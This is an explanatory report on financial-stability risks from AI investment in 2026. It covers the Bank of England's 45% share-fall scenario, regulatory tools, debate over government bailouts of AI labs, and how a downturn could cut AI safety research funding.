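Governments also have less room to spend their way out of a recession. In advanced economies, budget deficits, excluding interest payments and adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9% of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1% in the previous two decades.

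### The Bank of England's 45% scenario

The Bank of England combined several of these effects in a scenario published in July 2026. In it, investors decide that AI will be less productive and less profitable than expected. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, credit spreads on corporate debt widen by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points.

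Wider credit spreads cause about 50% of the fall in output, or 1.1 percentage points. Lower share prices cause about 36%, or 0.8 points, which leaves about 0.3 points for everything else. Few big AI companies are listed in London, so most of the damage comes from higher borrowing costs and losses on foreign shares, which a forecast based only on the UK's own AI industry would miss.

If the 2.2 points are relative to the growth the UK would otherwise have had, as is usual in such exercises, the result could be a fairly mild recession. An economy that would have grown by 2% over the period would instead shrink by about 0.2%.

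The Bank judged that UK banks could cope because they had already passed tests with worse economic conditions. In its 2025 stress test, UK output fell by 5%, unemployment rose to 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%. Banks now have much more capital to absorb losses than they did in 2008. Bailey also told the Treasury Committee that UK households and companies were not stretched by their debts, so fewer of them should default in a recession.

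That reasoning is sound for ordinary loans, but it leaves the banks' AI exposure partly untested. The same recession can do very different damage to a bank that lent to homeowners and a bank that lent to a fund that holds data center loans. The Bank itself warned that financial firms may not know their full direct and indirect exposure to AI companies.

The scenario's most important assumption is that the markets for US and UK government bonds keep working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious otherwise. The UK market stopped working well in September 2022, when falling prices forced pension funds to sell government bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank had to buy £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

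The scenario also covers only the UK. An AI bust would probably hurt the United States more, since Americans own more of the shares and do more of the building. The Bank used data from no later than June, before much of the year's AI borrowing took place. It gave no probability for the scenario, so the 45% is an assumption about how bad things might get, not a forecast.

### How official judgments changed in 2026

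Central banks had worried about AI share prices before 2026. In December 2025, the Bank of England warned of a possible "sharp correction" and compared US share prices with those before the dot-com crash, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. But officials generally thought a fall would mostly hurt shareholders.

The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in October 2025 that the AI boom could end in a bust, as the dot-com boom did, but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because companies were not relying on debt to pay for their AI investment. The IMF estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter lending, would lower global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

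That January, Aldasoro and colleagues similarly wrote in their BIS paper that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate".

By June, the BIS was more worried. It wrote that a fall in share prices could lead lenders to reassess all kinds of companies and cause a "corporate credit freeze". Shares and corporate bonds seldom fall sharply together, but the BIS noted that they did in the 2008 crisis and in March 2020, when investors rushed to turn assets into cash at the start of the pandemic. It thought a new shock could be similarly disruptive.

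The BIS may not have reversed its position between January and June. The January paper gave its authors' views, while the annual report gave the BIS's own. The June chapter also described what could happen in a bad case without estimating how likely it was. But the situation had also changed, because AI companies had borrowed heavily in the months between.

The Bank of England gave much the same explanation in July. It said AI companies had started the year with fairly little debt, which had limited the danger, but the risks were now "building rapidly". When members of parliament asked Bailey whether the risk of instability had grown since January, he said it had, but mainly because of the conflict in the Middle East and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

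Australia's central bank was more cautious in October. It said AI investment could make the financial system more vulnerable if it kept growing at its current pace, according to Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026). It was particularly concerned that special purpose vehicles could create "hidden exposures" and that lenders could lose money if returns disappointed.

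The warnings became more frequent in November. In a speech, Bailey warned that markets could overvalue AI's returns, profits could arrive late, or the public could lose trust in the technology (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). The ECB warned of an "abrupt repricing" of AI shares (Euronews, *ECB warns AI share boom could end in 'abrupt repricing'*, 2026). The minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee also cited risks from AI (Central Banking, *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble*, 2026).

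The Bank of England gave the strongest warning on November 26, when it said AI's increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" financing was making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. In July it had described this mostly as a risk for the coming years.

These institutions agree that AI shares could fall sharply, but they differ on what would turn the fall into a financial crisis. The Bank of England stresses the links between markets, while the ECB is most concerned about non-banks, because euro-area banks have little direct exposure. The Federal Reserve's November report focused on promised payments that don't appear as debt. Fed officials also differ. John Williams sounded calmer about AI borrowing in the summer than Michael Barr has since.

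Gourinchas's 2025 argument has held up least well. Shareholders and companies' own profits still fund most AI investment, but debt now funds too much of it to dismiss.

### What recent shocks showed

AI shares have already fallen suddenly several times. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at that time. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivaled leading American models and seemed to have cost far less to train, and investors worried that labs would need fewer chips.

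The losses spread to other companies that depended on AI construction, including electricity producers. But the S&P 500 fell only 1.5%, and Nvidia caused most of that. Many companies outside technology gained value. Investors bought government bonds, so interest rates fell. Nvidia's shares rose 9% the next day and reached a new record in June.

The large fall in one AI company's share price after DeepSeek's release did not start a general panic. But this doesn't show what would happen if customers cancelled orders, because the hyperscalers kept building. AI companies also had much less debt then than they do now.

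A broader shock came in early 2026 with the conflict in the Middle East. Global share prices fell by 9% between late February and the end of March, and credit spreads widened. Hedge funds sold UK government bonds, which made price swings larger, but the market kept working. Shares and corporate bonds soon recovered, partly because of investors' strong confidence in AI, which would be missing in an AI bust.

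The swings in the autumn of 2026 were a better test because they began with AI itself, as investors repeatedly changed their minds about how much AI companies would earn. The Bank of England found that weaknesses it had already identified made some of the price moves larger, but that trouble in one market seldom spread to another. French government bond prices fell at around the same time, partly because hedge funds were selling. UK government bonds were hardly affected.

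These episodes are encouraging evidence that the financial system can handle volatile share prices, and they came when AI debt was already large. But the hyperscalers were still raising their spending plans, and lenders were still buying their bonds. A long fall in AI spending would strain suppliers and developers for months, and none of these episodes lasted long enough to do that.

### Would a bust look more like 2000 or 2008?

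The size of the losses would not by itself determine whether an AI bust became a financial crisis. The dot-com crash wiped out about $5 trillion of market value on the Nasdaq alone without causing a banking crisis. In 2007, risky American "subprime" mortgages totaled only about $1.3 trillion, and most of that was eventually repaid, but the losses brought down some of the world's largest financial firms.

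Those firms had borrowed far more. In 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of its own money, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of its assets could wipe out that money. By the formula above, a firm with that much debt would have to sell $29 billion of assets after losing $1 billion. Most people who owned dot-com shares had no debt against them, so they didn't have to sell when prices fell.

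| | Dot-com bust | Financial crisis | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% | 45% in the Bank of England's scenario |
| Assets that lost value | Technology shares, telecom debt | Houses, mortgages and securities based on them | Would include AI shares, data centers and chips |
| Who took the losses | Mainly shareholders and bondholders | Banks with very little capital | Probably shareholders first, then bond funds, insurers and private credit funds |
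| Loans that lenders could quickly withdraw | Few | A great many | Mainly loans to hedge funds |
| Central banks when it began | Able to cut rates sharply | Able to cut rates sharply | Raising rates |

On this evidence, an AI bust would probably look more like the dot-com bust of 2000, but with larger losses for lenders. Most owners of AI shares and bonds could lose money without having to sell. The biggest AI companies are very profitable, and banks are in much better condition than in 2007.

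The special purpose vehicles partly resemble those that banks used before the 2008 crisis. The banks kept mortgage securities in separate entities that didn't appear on their balance sheets, then had to rescue those entities when they got into trouble. Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets in late 2007. Meta's guarantee for its Hyperion data center could also bring a hidden cost back to the company. But the banks' entities had borrowed for a few weeks or months at a time and collapsed when lenders stopped renewing the loans. The bonds that financed Hyperion don't mature until 2049, so their owners can't demand early repayment just because they are nervous.

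An AI bust would be more like the 2008 financial crisis if investors had borrowed short-term to buy long-term data center debt. For example, a hedge fund might buy $1 billion of data center bonds with $900 million borrowed from a bank for a month at a time. The data center could have decades to repay its debt, but the fund would have to sell the bonds as soon as the bank refused to renew the loan. Nobody has published a figure for how much AI debt investors hold this way.

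Secrecy would make this worse. In 2008, banks stopped lending to each other partly because they couldn't tell who was about to fail. If several lenders had claims on the same chips, or a supplier had guaranteed more debt than it could pay, investors might pull back from sound AI companies as well as weak ones.

Interest rates are the other large difference from 2000. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which helped keep that recession mild. In late 2026, central banks were raising rates to fight inflation, and some Federal Reserve officials had suggested an increase of half a percentage point in December, according to Central Banking. An AI bust would reduce spending and probably inflation, so central banks could start cutting rates. But if energy prices kept inflation high, they might hesitate to do so while companies were failing. If investors also doubted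 that governments could repay their debts, shares and government bonds could fall together, and hedge funds would have to sell both.

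## What can regulators do, and would governments rescue AI companies?

Financial regulators have the most power over banks, but AI companies borrow mainly from bond investors and private funds. Regulators can make banks strong enough to survive an AI bust, but they can't order Meta or OpenAI to build less. In November 2025, the US administration ruled out a bailout of AI companies, but it has since considered buying stakes in them.

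### What regulators can see

A supervisor can ask a bank for details of every loan it has made to a data center developer. Listed companies publish their bonds, leases and purchase commitments, though often only as totals. Regulators know much less about debt that passes through several owners. An SPV might borrow from a private credit fund that has itself borrowed from a bank and raised money from an insurer. The bank's supervisor sees the loan to the fund, and the insurer's regulator sees the investment, but neither may know that both depend on the same data center.

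Contract terms are also hard to find, including which commitments a company could cancel and what would trigger a guarantee. Most of the borrowers are American, so the Bank of England can warn about them but has little authority over them.

### The Bank of England's monitoring framework

In July 2026, the Bank of England published a framework for spotting trouble in AI finance before losses appear. It follows four things:

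1. whether AI companies can get the chips, electricity and buildings they need
2. whether investors and lenders will keep funding them
3. what AI systems can do reliably
4. how quickly businesses and individuals adopt them

The Bank's staff combine technical evidence with financial data, surveys of adoption and labor market figures. The four factors matter most together. If construction and lending continue while adoption stalls, debt grows without the revenue to repay it. If adoption is fast but grid connections are late, a developer with a willing tenant may still miss its loan payments.

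Investment forecasts can change faster than regulators usually update their assessments. In December 2025, analysts thought the hyperscalers would invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, they expected more than $1 trillion.

The Bank also wants financial firms to check whether their investments are as varied as they look. A pension fund might own shares in an electricity company to balance its technology shares. If the electricity company has built power stations for data centers, both sets of shares could fall together.

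### The private-markets exercise

The Bank is also studying how stress could spread through private credit and other private markets. Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot com bubble* reported the plan in December 2025. In this type of exercise, firms say how they would respond to a severe shock, and the Bank checks whether their plans are compatible, without passing or failing individual firms.

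For example, five funds might each plan to raise £2 billion in a crisis by selling loans. If the likely buyers would spend only £3 billion in total, the funds can't all carry out their plans, even though each plan looks sensible alone. A test of one fund or one bank would miss this shortfall.

The Bank's first such exercise led it to explore changes to the market where investors borrow against UK government bonds. The new exercise covers private markets in general, so AI loans are only part of it.

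### The main tools

| Tool | Risk it reduces | Who can use it in the UK | Who can use it in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Investors misjudge what a company owes | Financial Conduct Authority | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Bank stress tests | A bank has too little capital for a severe recession | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
| Bank capital requirements | Loan losses make a bank fail or stop lending | Bank of England | Federal Reserve and other bank regulators |
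| Limits on lending to private credit funds | Funds pass their losses to banks | Bank of England | Federal Reserve and other bank regulators |
| Insurance rules | Insurers own too much risky debt or all sell it together | Bank of England | State insurance regulators |
| Investment fund rules | Withdrawals or borrowing force funds to sell | Financial Conduct Authority | SEC |

**Disclosure** would help most if companies had to show when each commitment falls due, which ones they can cancel, and how much SPV debt they have guaranteed. Lenders could then charge risky companies more before they got into trouble. Companies would object that the details would reveal their prices to rivals. Rules for listed companies wouldn't apply to OpenAI until it sells shares or bonds to the public.

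**Stress tests** show only whether a bank could absorb the losses in the test's scenario. The Bank of England could ask banks to assume that several data center developers and the funds that lent to them default at once. Its 2027 test starts early next year.

**Limits on lending to funds** already exist in a basic form. International rules generally stop a bank from lending more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or connected group, but a bank could still lend to 20 separate funds that all own data center debt. Supervisors could close this gap by treating those loans as one exposure or requiring banks to hold more capital against them.

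Regulators also have to watch for risk that leaves one bank and returns to the banking system through another. Suppose a bank pays a fund to cover the first £50 million of losses on a group of loans. The bank needs less capital, but if the fund borrowed the £50 million from another bank, some of the risk is still in the banking system. The Bank of England says it is thoroughly testing the more complex deals of this kind.

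According to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026), the Bank of England heard that some private credit funds were choosing projects more carefully and trying to reduce their AI exposure or pass it to others. This protects those funds but makes the final owners of the debt harder to trace.

**Insurance rules** can require insurers to hold more capital against data center debt that would be hard to sell. Insurers may also have to pay claims when AI systems cause harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that most of this risk falls under existing policies that don't mention AI, and that insurers haven't priced it. They suggest government backstops for AI catastrophes too large for private insurers. Such a backstop would help pay for the damage, not repay a failed lab's lenders.

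**Fund rules** can make investors give months of notice before they withdraw money, so a fund has time to sell its loans. Regulators can also limit borrowing through "haircuts", the gap between what an asset is worth and what a lender will advance against it. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs $2 of its own money to buy $100 of bonds, so it can hold bonds worth up to 50 times its own money, while with no haircut there is no limit. Stephen Blyth, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee that haircuts would be very effective at making markets more stable.

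### Why the Bank is easing capital rules

When the Bank of England warned about AI financing in November 2026, it also announced plans to lower capital requirements for some banks. A year earlier, it had warned about AI share prices while cutting UK banks' capital requirements for the first time since the 2008 crisis, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*.

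Capital is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. Regulators set the minimum as a share of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. For large banks that lend mainly within the UK, the average requirement would fall from 13.6% to 13%, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). A bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need £26 billion of capital instead of £27.2 billion.

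Together with other changes proposed in 2026, the plan would free at least £8 billion of capital across the major banks. The Bank estimates that this could support £175 billion of new loans if banks used all of it for lending.

One reason the Bank gives for the change is that its review found the old rules fell too heavily on domestic lenders, even though stress tests hadn't shown that these banks were necessarily more exposed to recessions. Another is that some rules overlapped. A&O Shearman's *UK FPC assessment of bank capital requirements* (2025) explains that when the Bank lowered its overall benchmark from 14% to 13% in December 2025, it cited better measurement of risk, safer loan portfolios and the reduced importance of some banks to the financial system.

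The Bank is also keeping a 2% buffer that it can release in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. It won't reduce capital requirements much further, because doing so "would risk financial instability", according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

The plan is unlikely to produce much new lending. UK banks' lending to households and businesses was already 9% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. The major banks also paid £9.2 billion to shareholders that quarter, more than the minimum the plan would free. Andrew Bailey told the Treasury Committee in July that bank capital is "not fixed at all", because healthy banks can add to it from their profits.

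Most of the danger from AI comes from a related change to the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with all its assets, regardless of risk. In July, the Bank proposed lowering the required ratio by about 0.2 percentage points. The ratio was then the tightest limit for three of the UK's seven largest banks, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*.

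The committee agreed that the old leverage rule treated domestic lenders unfairly, but members disagreed about the wider effects of changing it. Blyth explained that the change would slightly ease the rules for some other institutions, which might then lend more to investors such as hedge funds. Bailey preferred to deal with that risk through rules for markets, though he admitted that the Bank's ideas for such rules had received mixed responses. The Bank planned more work on the question before finalizing the change.

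A small cut for banks that mostly make mortgages and business loans is compatible with a warning about AI debt. Making it easier for banks to fund hedge funds is harder to defend until the market rules are in place.

### The "backstop" dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She said a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more for each dollar of equity, according to Egypt Independent.

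The second effect can be very large. If lenders will fund 60% of a project, a company with $10 billion of its own can build $25 billion of data centers. If a guarantee persuades lenders to fund 90%, the same company can build $100 billion.

After strong criticism, Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the US had at least five major frontier labs and others would replace any that failed, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). Officials then said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

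Friar had described a guarantee, which a government gives before a company gets into trouble, while Sacks ruled out a bailout, which comes afterwards. Taxpayers could lose money on either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected both. But OpenAI had also proposed that AI data centers qualify for federal manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. Such incentives would lower OpenAI's costs without the government promising to repay its lenders.

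### Public loans, stakes and contracts

The US government already supports parts of the AI industry in other ways:

- **Loans.** Less than two weeks after the dispute, the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to Constellation to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years.
- **Stakes.** In August 2025, the government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised as grants.
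- **Purchases.** The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. That is roughly what Anthropic now earns in a day.

None of these deals commits the government to repaying a frontier lab's debts. But by November 2026, President Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026). *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign page by The People United, says OpenAI had offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company.

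A stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits, but it would also give the government a reason to protect the company. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 10% stake would be worth about $85 billion. Refusing to rescue OpenAI, or regulating it strictly, could then cost the government a lot of money.

### Why an expected rescue encourages risky borrowing

People take more risks when someone else will bear the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion for a year to build a data center. It has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the lender recovers only 40% of the loan. If safe government bonds pay 4%, the lender needs an interest rate *r* that gives the same average return:

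*0.9 × (1 + r) + 0.1 × share recovered after a failure = 1.04*

| Chance that the government repays the loan | Average share recovered after a failure | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 70% | 7.8% |
| Certain | 100% | 4.4% |

If the data center will earn 9% when it succeeds, the developer won't build it at an interest rate of 11.1% but will at 7.8%. Counting the chance of failure, the project earns 2.1% on average, so the money would have earned more in government bonds. The developer builds it anyway because taxpayers bear an average loss of $30 million.

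Lenders can expect a rescue even if officials deny that one will come. Before 2008, the US government did not formally guarantee the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but investors assumed it would help. Economists estimated that this belief cut the companies' borrowing costs by around 0.4 percentage points. The government took control of both companies in September 2008 and eventually put about $190 billion into them.

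In 2025, lenders didn't seem to expect governments to rescue AI companies, at least not the smaller ones, since CoreWeave and TeraWulf both had to pay high interest rates on their bonds.

### Would governments keep their word?

An AI bailout has opponents on both the left and the right. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry. Kyrylenko, writing in a conservative magazine, argues that government stakes in AI companies would concentrate power in Washington.

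That opposition might not survive a crisis. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. The S&P 500 fell by almost 9% that day, and the House approved a revised version four days later.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argues that technology companies differ from banks because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and none of them is too big to fail. He is probably right about a single lab. But if many lenders were in trouble too, the government could help the AI industry without rescuing a specific lab. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds, and borrowing became easier for large companies almost immediately, though the Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion. A similar promise during an AI bust would help hyperscalers, even if the government kept its pledge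 not to bail out AI companies.

### Saving the service without saving the company

A government can keep an AI model available without protecting the shareholders or lenders of the company that made it. US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court stops creditors from collecting their debts. The company can abandon contracts it no longer wants, and those suppliers then wait for payment with the other creditors. Another firm can buy the data centers or the model.

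Keeping Claude running could cost far less than rescuing all of Anthropic. The company has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming decades, but the computing power that serves its paying customers cost about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, much less than those customers paid. If Anthropic failed, a fairly small temporary loan could keep Claude running while a court looked for a buyer. The service would still need engineers and security staff, and the model would fall behind its rivals if nobody paid to train a successor.

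One precedent is the satellite phone company Iridium, which went bankrupt in 1999 after spending about $5 billion on its network. Its owners were preparing to destroy the satellites when the Pentagon agreed, in December 2000, to pay $72 million for two years of service. New investors bought the network for about $25 million. The military kept its phone service, but the original investors lost nearly everything.

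### National security or orderly failure?

Supporters of public help can argue that frontier AI is too important to depend on investor sentiment. Friar called it "almost a national strategic asset". The armed forces and intelligence agencies may come to rely on a lab's models, and its best researchers could leave for other countries if it collapsed. A long pause in American investment could also let China catch up. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so many businesses would suffer if a major model suddenly disappeared.

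These are good reasons to protect the models, data centers and skilled staff, but weak reasons to repay investors. The US government can already block many foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and rival labs could hire the researchers. Sacks's argument that other labs would replace a failed lab is reasonable if only one fails, but much weaker if several fail together because they share suppliers and lenders.

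An orderly failure has to be planned in advance. Large banks must plan for their own collapse, and authorities have special powers to take them over quickly. AI labs mostly rely on ordinary bankruptcy law, which was not designed for a company whose most valuable asset is a file that someone could copy. A useful plan would name a cloud company that could run the models, keep paying the staff who protect them from theft, and give customers time to switch. Any public loan would be repaid before older debts, and shareholders would take the first losses. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse a bailout. Refusing would be easier if they knew that hospitals and government agencies could still use the models the day after a lab failed.

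## How does safety research depend on AI money?

Much of the money for AI safety research comes from the labs themselves or from donors who got rich on technology shares. If a lab failed, keeping its models running would protect its customers, but its safety researchers could still lose their jobs. Philanthropic funders expected to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly four fifths of it from funders whose main backers own part of OpenAI or invested early in Anthropic.

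Labs don't publish what they spend on safety, so nobody knows the total. Past downturns suggest that if AI shares fell sharply, donors would cut new grants and companies would cut safety staff. There is much less evidence that a bust would slow dangerous AI development.

### Estimates by source

The most detailed public count of philanthropic money is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of major funders. Its figures add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided $400 million of the 2025 total and expected to give $1 billion in 2026.

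These totals include training programs, events and policy work as well as research, and Coefficient's figure includes a fund for work on other global catastrophes. They leave out grants that Coefficient doesn't publish. Some of the 2026 figures are rough guesses. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is twice what it moved in the first half of the year.

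Governments are a newer source of funding. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and funds research, said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year. Canada has promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, and ARIA, a British research agency, has a £59 million program on provably safe AI. Together, the three come to a little over $100 million a year.

According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the bulletin's figure of $540 million for 2025, even after adding American, Australian and EU programs. The analysis may count several years of a government budget in a single year, or miss many private grants.

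| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | About $540m | Grants for research, training and policy | Unpublished grants, some double counting |
| Philanthropy, 2026 | About $1.8bn | The same funders' expected giving | Several figures are guesses |
| Three government programs, mid-2020s | Just over $100m a year | Two national institutes and ARIA's program | Other countries and agencies |
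| Safety start-ups | About $268m | Venture capital | Companies may spend it over many years, partly on products |
| Universities | No reliable total | | Salaries and students that no safety grant pays for |
| Frontier labs | No published total | | Nearly everything |

The $1.8 billion is less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest in an average day. (They plan to invest about $2 billion a day in 2026.)

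### Why labs' safety spending is hard to measure

The missing figure for labs could easily be larger than all the others. Anthropic's costs were about $70 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. If it spent 1% of that on safety research, that would be about $700 million, more than all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025, and 5% would be about $3.5 billion.

Company accounts usually don't separate safety research from other research and development. Many engineers divide their time between safety and other work, and both kinds of work use the same chips. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The cost of that work would appear as spending on computing power, so counting safety researchers would miss it.

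Even with full access to the accounts, people would disagree about what to count as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of which behavior is better. They saw it as safety research because it could teach a system goals that are hard to write down. The same method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

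If a lab spent $200 million teaching a model to follow instructions, $50 million testing whether it can help build weapons, and $30 million studying how it works inside, its safety spending would be $280 million under a broad definition and $80 million under a narrow one that leaves out the instruction training. One way to decide what counts is to ask whether the lab would pay for the work even if it didn't help sales, but outsiders can't check the answer.

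Grant totals are also an incomplete measure of spending on safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of how models work inside, although the subject attracts a great deal of scientific attention. Labs do much of that research with their own money.

### Where the donors' money comes from

Coefficient gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the round. Other investors included Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences funds safety research, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic.

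A research group can therefore have several funders and still depend on the same few companies. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each of which has a main donor who invested in Anthropic in 2021.

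Donors with shares in a lab might avoid funding work that could hurt it. Tallinn is a counterexample, because the fund he pays for supports efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches. Less determined donors may still avoid such work.

**The OpenAI Foundation**, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held a stake in the company worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the stake will be worth more if the company succeeds, and that the foundation will use it to pay for philanthropy.

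The OpenAI Foundation has given away little so far compared with its wealth. In 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 community nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). That was about 0.03% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. It has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", but Fortune (2026) noted that the foundation gave no time frame.

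In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Only part of that is for AI safety. The money also covers medical research, jobs and community programs, and the AI resilience program includes biosecurity and children's use of AI. The bulletin's guess for the foundation's 2026 giving to AI safety is $250 million.

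**Anthropic's founders and staff** could become much larger donors. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites a Forbes estimate that each owned about 1.8% of the company in early 2026. The pledges were worth about $38 billion at the February valuation of $380 billion. They would be worth about $160 billion at November's valuation of about $1.6 trillion, or somewhat less because later share sales have diluted the founders' stakes.

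Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). That would be worth about $80 billion. But neither pledge is specifically for AI safety. Dario Amodei has linked the founders' giving to his fear that AI will concentrate wealth, so they may give much of the money to other causes.

Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February. Employees could also sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Selling fixes the value of a donor's future gift, which could otherwise end up far larger or far smaller.

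### What a 50% fall would do to grants

A hypothetical foundation owns 100 million Anthropic shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. It has already promised $300 million of this year's budget to research groups with multi-year grants. Anthropic shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

| | At $97 a share | At $48.50 a share |
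|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $9.7bn | $4.85bn |
| Yearly budget at 5% | $485m | $243m |
| Already promised | $300m | $300m |
| Left for new grants | $185m | -$57m |

If the shares fell by half, all the money for new grants would disappear. Young researchers and new organizations would suffer first, because they have no multi-year grants yet.

The foundation could instead keep giving $485 million a year. It would have to sell 10 million shares a year rather than 5 million, so if the share price then stayed the same, its holding would last 10 years rather than 20. Many large foundations could afford this for a few years, but they might not want to sell shares while they hope the price will recover.

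If Anthropic's valuation fell by 50%, giving wouldn't necessarily drop below its earlier level. The company would still be worth about $800 billion, more than twice its February valuation, and a donor who planned grants in February could still pay for all of them. Organizations that hire people based on pledges made at November's prices would be at risk.

The OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake in OpenAI could halve in value and still cover the $25 billion the foundation has promised. But OpenAI's shares aren't listed, so the foundation needs private buyers or a stock market listing to turn them into cash, and both would be harder to get in an AI bust.

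### FTX and the 2022 downturn

Safety researchers have already seen a major donor's wealth disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

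In November, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. The fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some researchers had already left jobs or hired staff because of those promises.

Organizations that had already received FTX's money could also lose it. FTX had used customers' deposits, so its bankruptcy managers asked for donations back. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million. FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic for $500 million. The bankruptcy managers sold it for about $1.3 billion in 2024 to repay creditors, long before Anthropic's value passed $1 trillion.

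An AI bust would probably hurt any one donor less than FTX's collapse hurt Bankman-Fried. His fortune fell to almost nothing within days, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Anthropic's shares could halve without giving anyone a legal claim on past grants. But FTX was one donor among several. In an AI bust, most of the large safety funders could lose money at the same time, so fewer could replace lost grants.

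Coefficient's experience in 2022 is a closer precedent. Meta's shares fell 64% that year, and other technology shares fell too. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had tentatively planned to give $500 million to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. It reduced this to $350 million, mainly because its donors' assets had lost value. Those were global health charities, but the same donors fund much of AI safety.

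Most of the large funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* have supported AI safety for years. Donors who kept giving after the 2022 downturn would probably keep giving in another one, though they might give less.

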